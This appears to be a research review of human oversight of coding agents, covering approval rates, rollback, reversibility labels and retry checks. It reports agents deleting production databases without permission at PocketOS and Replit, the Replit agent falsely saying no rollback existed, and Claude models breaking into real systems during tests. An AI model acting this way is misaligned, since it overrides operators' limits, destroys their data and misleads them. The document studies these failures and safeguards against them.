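Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more. Those with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

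Anthropic thinks that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they seldom need to interrupt. With automatic approval on, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent. The rise in automatic approval may therefore reflect a different way of supervising, even though it looks like the carelessness that critics of easy retries predict. When users interrupt, they check the steps already taken and can stop the rest before they happen. For edits under version control, this shift matches what GoEX recommends, since the user judges results instead of proposals.

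Other explanations fit the same numbers. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. The study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start.

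Neither rate shows how many errors got through. Anthropic has some evidence on this from its own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That decline is harmless if it happened because the agent made fewer mistakes.

Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If 93% of the proposed actions are fine, a user who studies every prompt will approve 93% of them, but a user who barely reads them and refuses one now and then might have the same approval rate.

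Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has published later figures for a mode in which a model reviews the actions that need judgment. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the tool interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. The 7% counts interruptions by the tool, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 9%. A low interruption rate could mean that the model's checks have replaced the user's, or that some risky actions now go unchecked.

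### When developers read the code

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers talked most about reviewing code after the agent had finished. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), an observational study, found more live supervision. Developers in that study tended to follow the agent's work as it happened, and after 75% of its responses they also read its explanation or the diff (the list of changed lines).

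Developers mostly read code after the agent writes it and before they release it. This does little harm as long as the unread code stays in a working copy. Dhanorkar's interviewees were more careful when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Even when a retry costs little to compute, a person may have to spend a lot of time reviewing it. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to reread everything after each new version because the agent might have changed something unrelated. Suppose each version has an independent 50% chance of being wrong, and a review takes 20 minutes and finds every error. The developer then needs two reviews on average, or 40 minutes.

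This gives operators a reason to get the first attempt right, and some of the developers put effort into a design beforehand so they would have less to change later. It also gives them a reason to read less carefully. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or judged the work by how good the agent's plan had looked. A reviewer who relies on tests this way will miss any errors the tests miss.

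A lot of agent-written code never reaches the finished project. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have them logged. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that in some 6,000 sessions, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into final commits, the versions that developers save in a project's history. Much correction therefore happens after the first attempt. But the figure doesn't show whether developers or agents discarded the rest, and an agent that rewrites its own function three times discards three versions that nobody had to read.

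### Approving commands

Even a careful reading of the code doesn't cover everything an agent does, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace there. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review.

| Group | Often approved at least one kind of action without close review |
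| --- | --- |
| All developers | 64% |
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or bad practice | 70% |
| Knew of none | 43% |

For each kind of action, including destructive commands, the share was between 21% and 36%. The gap between careful code reviewers and the others is small enough to be due to chance. Under the decision rule, many of these commands deserve a closer look than the code, because Git can revert bad code but can't restore a customer database.

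Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew about incidents did not tend to be more cautious, even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they showed no sign of compensating with extra safeguards. These findings rest on self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative.

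Developers in the survey also said what would make them grant agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, they asked for firmer limits, more visible actions or an undo. So some operators would supervise an agent less if they could reverse its actions, which is sensible if they are right about which actions the undo covers.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

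The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway that contained the live data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it turned out to allow far more.

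When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also wrote that it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation and had not asked Crane first. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The list of skipped checks is easier to trust than the stated guess, because it could be checked against a log of the agent's actions.

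Any of these checks would have taken very little effort compared with the possible loss. Suppose looking up the volume cost £1 and would expose 80% of such errors, and losing the live database cost £50,000. The lookup was worth making if the chance of having the wrong volume was above 1 in 40,000. If the agent's explanation is accurate, it mistook the volume for part of a test system and so acted as though the loss would be close to nothing. Deleting before checking can be a reasonable habit in a system the operator can easily rebuild.

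Anthropic gives a milder example from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent deleted branches from the shared remote copy. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the backups seemed to be lost too. Crane had to use a three-month-old copy. He spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect cars.

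The deletion had made Railway's ordinary backups look unavailable, according to the company's statement by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. It restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane that Sunday, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

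Crane had also misjudged his position. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. For more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. In the decision rule's terms, the undo was eventually complete, but it was far more burdensome for PocketOS and its customers than a retry.

Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. A user who had learned from the dashboard that deletions were reversible would therefore have been wrong about the agent's deletion. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same interface (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was permanent and did not mention disaster backups.

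The rescue then gave another customer false hope of getting the same help as PocketOS. This customer had deleted data from inside a database and asked for help in a support thread called *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway's staff answered that the cases were very different, because the agent at PocketOS had deleted a whole volume, which Railway's own safeguards cover.

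These cases are also a reason to be careful with Anthropic's 0.8%. A model that judges an action from the surrounding text can repeat a mistake in that text. It might well have classed the PocketOS deletion as a harmless change to a test system.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent made the opposite mistake about a rollback. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing without his permission. It deleted a live database anyway, with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

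The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked, according to his posts in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes as covered by a rollback, so reading it would at least have raised doubts about the agent's claim.

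An agent that expects an undo where none exists may check too little before it acts. If an agent instead wrongly reports after acting that no undo exists, the operator may rebuild everything by hand or overwrite recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. His agent's claim after the deletion isn't evidence of what it assumed beforehand. If it had considered the deletion permanent when it acted, it would have had good reason to ask first.

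Lemkin and Crane were lucky to get their data back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a later case in which a finished season was lost and the show couldn't air.

### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

A mistake in a simulation harms nothing outside it, and the tester can reset everything afterwards. While testing the cybersecurity skills of several Claude models, Anthropic told them they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and in four incidents they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and said the models seemed to have believed that their targets were part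 of the simulation.

Anthropic revised this explanation in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had tended to discount or misread evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The same caution applies to the explanations that the agents gave Crane and Lemkin.

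To test the models' stated reasons, researchers restarted them from points in the original records after editing the evidence in front of them. The models responded differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the edits made it clearer that its surroundings were real, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead significantly less often when the edits suggested that nobody had authorised this.
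- An internal research model had stopped in the original incident once it realised that its surroundings were real. In most of the reruns it carried on.

Stronger signs of a real setting mostly did not make Mythos 5 more careful, so the harmlessness of mistakes in a simulation can't by itself explain what it did. The evidence was also clear enough for the model to understand. When separate copies saw the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the record, they were much more likely to judge that the system was real.

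These reruns varied the apparent stakes and the authorisation, but not how easily the model could retry or undo an action. No incident report shows what an agent or its operator would have done if retrying had been harder. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that its first three incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". Crane's agent might have deleted the volume even if it had known that the deletion was final, and Crane might have given it the same access even if he had known where the backups were. Incident reports are also a poor guide to how common carelessness is, because nobody writes one when an agent checks first and does no damage.

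Rerunning the agent could give better evidence than the record alone. Someone with the PocketOS record could restart the agent repeatedly from just before the deletion, varying only a line that says whether Railway can restore a deleted volume. If the agent looked up the volume less often when told that a restore was possible, then being able to undo the deletion would have made it less careful.

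Railway might be able to tell from its logs whether its customers behave the same way. Since late April 2026, deletions through its API have had the same 48-hour delay as deletions through the dashboard. If the delay has made customers and their agents less careful, the share of deletions that customers regret should have gone up. But Railway would have to measure regret by requests for help before the change and by uses of the undo after it, and an easy undo also reveals small mistakes that customers used to put up with.

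## Trials of checks, rollback and limits on retries

Railway made undo more complete by adding a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. Engineers have also built systems that require a check before an agent acts or retries, and systems that limit how often it can retry. All of these take time or leave some tasks unfinished, though not every trial measured how much.

### Undo as a general command

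In 2024, Patil and colleagues designed GoEX so that people could judge an agent's actions by their results. That requires as many actions as possible to be reversible. The language model can write an undo command for each action, or GoEX can keep versions, using Git for files and transactions for databases. A database transaction is a group of changes that the database can cancel until the user accepts them.

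A transaction guarantees the undo but slows the work down, because other users may have to wait until the first user accepts or cancels the changes. An undo command written by the model avoids the wait but may be wrong. For files and databases, GoEX first tests the command in an isolated copy, which for a database is a small imitation that the model generates. For web services, GoEX records whether an undo worked, so the model can be wrong about each kind of action once. Even one failure may be too many, because the record only helps with later actions. It would not reverse the refunds if the shop's agent refunded four thousand customers by mistake and its undo command failed.

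GoEX doesn't penalize retries or require a check before an action. For actions it can't undo, it limits the agent's credentials by matching words in the user's request, so a request to send a Slack message gives the agent access to the Slack account but not the bank account. Patil and colleagues expected undo to use extra memory and computing but measured neither. They also didn't measure how often users noticed a mistake in time to undo it, although the case for judging actions afterwards depends on this.

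*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an undo for every consequential action where technically feasible. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Two test suites for agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, also give developers no credit for adding an undo. The survey points out that they score whether an action was right but not whether the agent could undo a wrong one.

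### Rollback that keeps a lesson

Yu and colleagues measured whether rollback helps agents finish their tasks. Their system restores the conversation and the environment but keeps notes on the failed attempt. They tested it with three models on household tasks in a text game, simulated science experiments, and general questions that require tools. The table gives average success rates in percent.

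| Recovery method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.2 | 62.9 | 71.9 |
| Notes on failures, no rollback (Reflexion) | 43.9 | 58.1 | 73.5 |
| An earlier rollback system (GA-Rollback) | 41.0 | 47.7 | 70.0 |
| Rollback with notes (Yu and colleagues) | 47.0 | 69.4 | 76.5 |

Rollback with notes raised success by 5 to 8 percentage points compared with no recovery. GA-Rollback went back about three times per task on the science experiments, compared with about once for the new system, but it did worse than no recovery with two of the three models.

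The new system's notes and rollback both seem to matter. With DeepSeek-V3 on the science experiments, the success rate was 67.9% without recovery, 70.5% with notes alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both. The notes have to be precise, because the agent follows them literally on its next attempt. Suppose the shop's agent couldn't save a price because it had been logged out. A note that "saving doesn't work" would stop it from ever trying to save a price again, so the instructions require each note to state the conditions under which something failed.

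The reviews and notes took about ten extra model calls per task, on top of the agent's 42 or so steps. They can also take too much time on a short task. On the general questions, where agents had only 24 steps, the strongest model did slightly better with Reflexion than with the new system (52.6% against 50.7%).

These results don't show whether rollback made the agents less careful. The main comparisons count finished tasks, steps and rollbacks, but not mistakes before the first rollback. An agent that made more mistakes at first but recovered well could still score higher. The system does restrict rollback slightly, since each request uses one step, a reviewing model can reject it, and each task has a maximum number of rollbacks. The ablations varied when reviews happened but not these restrictions, so they can't show whether tighter ones would make the agent check more.

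### Undo and retry in cloud repair

*STRATUS* (2025) uses undo and retry to repair failures in cloud services. Under its central rule, "transactional no-regression", a repair may not leave the system worse than before. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), STRATUS lists the actions in each attempted repair, scores the severity of the fault, and depending on that score either keeps the changes or has a separate agent reverse them.

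Suppose 5% of the shop's orders are failing. The agent changes a payment setting and failures rise to 20%. STRATUS restores the setting, and the agent tries a different repair. Without the undo, the agent would have two faults to fix and would find it harder to tell which one caused which failures.

The *STRATUS* paper reports that the system repaired failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two test suites, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The undo may account for only part of the gain, because the comparison is between whole systems and STRATUS also divides the work among specialised agents. The rule forces a check, but only after the action. In the example, the shop loses an extra 15% of its orders until the agent restores the setting, and restoring it does not recover those orders.

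### Labelling actions by reversibility

An operator who wants to require approval only for irreversible actions must be able to identify them. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, because agents may use a few file-editing tools repeatedly.

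The labels are uncertain. Sufi later reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. Of these ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Some of the disagreement was about definitions, such as whether it matters that an outsider might see a change before the agent reverses it. Neither set of labels is known to be right, so the match rate doesn't measure accuracy, but it shows how much the labels depend on who writes them.

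Many tools also come with hints from their developers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes, the result differed from the label for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, an operator relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the labels required, and for 41 others, the operator would have sought an approval that the labels didn't require.

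The two researchers also tried some of the undo procedures. Restoring a saved file erased a colleague's later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version with both later ones, removed only the agent's change. If the two edits overlapped, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Waghmare and Sufi had labelled Git commits exactly restorable, but they found two exceptions. The usual undo moves the project back by one commit. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. If the agent had committed during an unfinished merge, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. The results show that a label can be wrong, but not how often, because Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for weaknesses.

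Labels might reduce the number of actions people have to approve. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recordings of agents at work, including 1,209 runs without any attack. In those runs, their labels, combined with a rule about sending data to outsiders, would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for asking before every change. Saving a copy before eligible file edits removed only one request, because these tasks involved hardly any private files. Coding agents edit files constantly, so saving copies could remove many more requests for them.

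### Blocking what can't be undone

In Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, a person writes rules in advance about what could reverse each tool's effects. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the change and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if no sequence exists.

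In tests with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points out of 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. The largest loss was on retail tasks, where the reward for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

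POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to return or exchange delivered goods 253 times. Customers often have good reasons to return things, so many of these attempts may have been right. In the decision rule, reversibility affects only K, the harm from an uncaught error, and not e, the chance that the action is wrong. If a customer has clearly asked to return a kettle, e is low, and blocking the return stops the agent from finishing the task but doesn't prevent an error.

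Even the gains on airline tasks may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model, the full system raised the reward by 0.080, while a version that blocked nearly every change raised it by 0.087. A weak model may do better on these tasks when it can change less. Kang and colleagues also warn that the reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

Asking the user about an irreversible action seems better than refusing it, because the answer can reveal whether the action is right. POLAR has a setting that does this, but the researchers withheld its results because their records conflicted. In any setting, a missing rule can do harm, because POLAR can approve an action based on the tool's recorded effects when nobody has recorded that the tool also has an irreversible one.

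### Checking commands and edits without a model

*Look Before You Leap* tests a check that needs no labels for reversibility. Before each shell command runs, a program checks that the command is well formed, calls a tool that exists, and uses options the tool accepts. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Once it had collected a tool's options, it typically took 2.55 milliseconds per command.

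Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, far more than a competent agent would produce. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 commands and 20 are invalid. At the measured rates, the check would stop 19 invalid commands and 98 valid ones, so more than four in five of the commands it stopped would be valid.

All the false alarms came from checking options, because the program can't always extract a complete list of them from a tool's help pages. The paper therefore suggests blocking a command only if it is malformed or calls a missing program, and warning about doubtful options. The checks for malformed commands and missing programs found half of the errors with no false alarms. But a shell would reject most such commands anyway, and the agent could then fix them. Checking beforehand helps mainly when the first part of a long command would run before the shell reached the mistake.

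(Ignoring one ambiguous type of option reduced false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors. The test contained no errors of that type, however, so the real loss is unknown.)

The paper's results on code edits are more relevant to retries, because a misplaced edit may give no error message. Suppose the shop's agent decides to replace line 12 of the settings file, and a colleague then adds a line at the top. The edit now overwrites the wrong setting. In the tests, when the text shifted by one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text they were replacing never did, because they failed visibly when the text didn't match.

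Approximate matching placed 97.7% of edits correctly after such changes to the file and silently misplaced the other 2.3%. A stricter method, which rejects any doubtful match, misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials but applied only about 51% of the edits in the comparable test. If one retry fixes each rejected edit, the strict method adds about 0.49 retries per edit and prevents about 0.023 silent errors. It is worth using if a silent error costs more than about 21 times as much as a retry, and at the shop's figures of £2 per retry and £100 per silent error, it costs 50 times as much.

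These errors were artificial. All 42 commands and 9 edits in the paper's small sample of real model output were valid, so the sample can't show how many mistakes the checks would prevent in practice. The checks also can't detect whether a valid command is a good idea, so a correctly written request to delete PocketOS's database would have passed.

### Checking before a retry

A lost confirmation can cause a duplicate payment as well as a duplicate email. Suppose the shop owes a customer a £40.50 refund. The payment company pays it, but the agent receives only a timeout. If the agent sends the request again, the customer gets £81.00.

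*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a layer of software between the agent and its tools that is meant to prevent this. After an unclear response, the software waits briefly and looks up the refund. If it finds the refund, it reports success and doesn't resend the request. It retries only if the lookup shows no refund, and it reuses the original idempotency key in case the first request was just delayed.

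The test used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks, setting up a customer account and recording an invoice. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 25 runs that contained a duplicate action.

| Rate of simulated faults | Customer task: blind retry | Customer task: check first | Invoice task: blind retry | Invoice task: check first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
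| Medium | 44 | 16 | 52 | 16 |
| High | 72 | 20 | 76 | 20 |

The check didn't reduce the number of finished tasks. At the highest fault rate, it raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. But a fifth of those successful runs still contained a duplicate, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

The comparison exaggerates how much an ordinary agent would gain. The blind-retry agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. RetryBench suggests that some current models use a key correctly when they have one, so an agent without such instructions might produce fewer duplicates.

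A separate test compared the two parts of the method on the customer task. Blind retries led to about 58% success and 42% duplicates. Checking and then retrying if necessary gave 72% and 28%, while checking and never retrying gave 80% and 20%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but retries added no visible benefit, and each one was another opportunity for a fault.

The method forces a check but doesn't penalize retries. It requires an extra lookup, a short wait, and a test written for each task to establish whether the action really succeeded. Mansoor and colleagues don't report how much time this adds.

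The keys can also fail to prevent duplicates when a language model rewords a message. The software calculates each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time, and reuses that key for its own retries. But if the model gives up on a call and later sends the price email again in slightly different words, the email gets a new key and the mail server treats it as a new message. An operator could avoid this by tying the key to the task, for example to the number of the order that needs a refund.

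### Retries that repeat the mistake

A retry may also do little because the agent makes the same choice again. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) tested agents that had to choose a tool from a list containing misleading alternatives. One such tool was described as an official, verified service for booking rooms but couldn't book anything. They calculated an upper limit on the success rate with 95% confidence.

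| Test | No retry | One retry | One retry, failed tool removed | Two retries, with the results of earlier attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools that look more trustworthy | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Many near-copies of the right tool | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

If a retry had the same chance of success as a first attempt, one retry would raise a success rate of 0.50 to 0.75. The limit rose only to 0.57, which suggests that a misleading tool usually misled the agent again. Removing the failed tool from the list helped about as much as adding the retry had. So an operator may gain more by changing what the agent has to work with than by allowing another identical attempt.

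These figures apply only to tasks where a wrong choice does no lasting damage. For destructive tasks, Yeon and colleagues count the first wrong choice as a failure, because a later success can't undo damage such as a leaked password. This is a scoring rule rather than an experimental finding, but it is a sensible one. Without it, an agent could leak a password, choose the right tool next and still get full marks.

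The method measures the effect of retries without penalizing them or adding a check. It is useful for deciding whether an agent is ready for a particular set of tools. However, the test simulated the feedback after each failure, and its agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model.

### Retry budgets

Retries also burden people who have nothing to do with the task. If a service is overloaded, every program that tries again adds to the load. Let f be the chance that an attempt fails, and n the number of attempts allowed. If failures are independent, each request leads on average to

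(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f)

attempts. With three attempts allowed and 1% of them failing, this is 1.01. If an overload causes 90% to fail, it is 2.71, so the service receives almost three times as much traffic when it is least able to handle it. Each program gains a better chance of getting through, while everyone else waits longer. This is another case where the party that retries doesn't bear the full cost.

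*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes two limits that Google puts on retries. Each request gets at most three attempts, and each client program has a *retry budget* that lets it retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. With the first limit alone, traffic can nearly triple during an overload. Adding the budget holds the increase to about 10%. Some requests then fail that might have succeeded on another attempt, but the service is more likely to recover.

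The book also warns against retrying at several levels of a system. If three levels each make up to four attempts, a single click can lead to 4³ = 64 database requests. This is easy to overlook with agents, because the model may retry a step that the software underneath is already repeating. In Mansoor's trial, each tool call had at most one retry, but the program that called the language model retried its own requests up to five times when the provider rate-limited them.

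When a retry budget makes retries scarce, using one on one task may leave none for another. That could encourage an operator to improve first attempts, although Google introduced the budget to protect servers. A budget limits how many retry requests a server receives, whereas an idempotency key prevents a second refund but still leaves the payment company to receive and answer every request.
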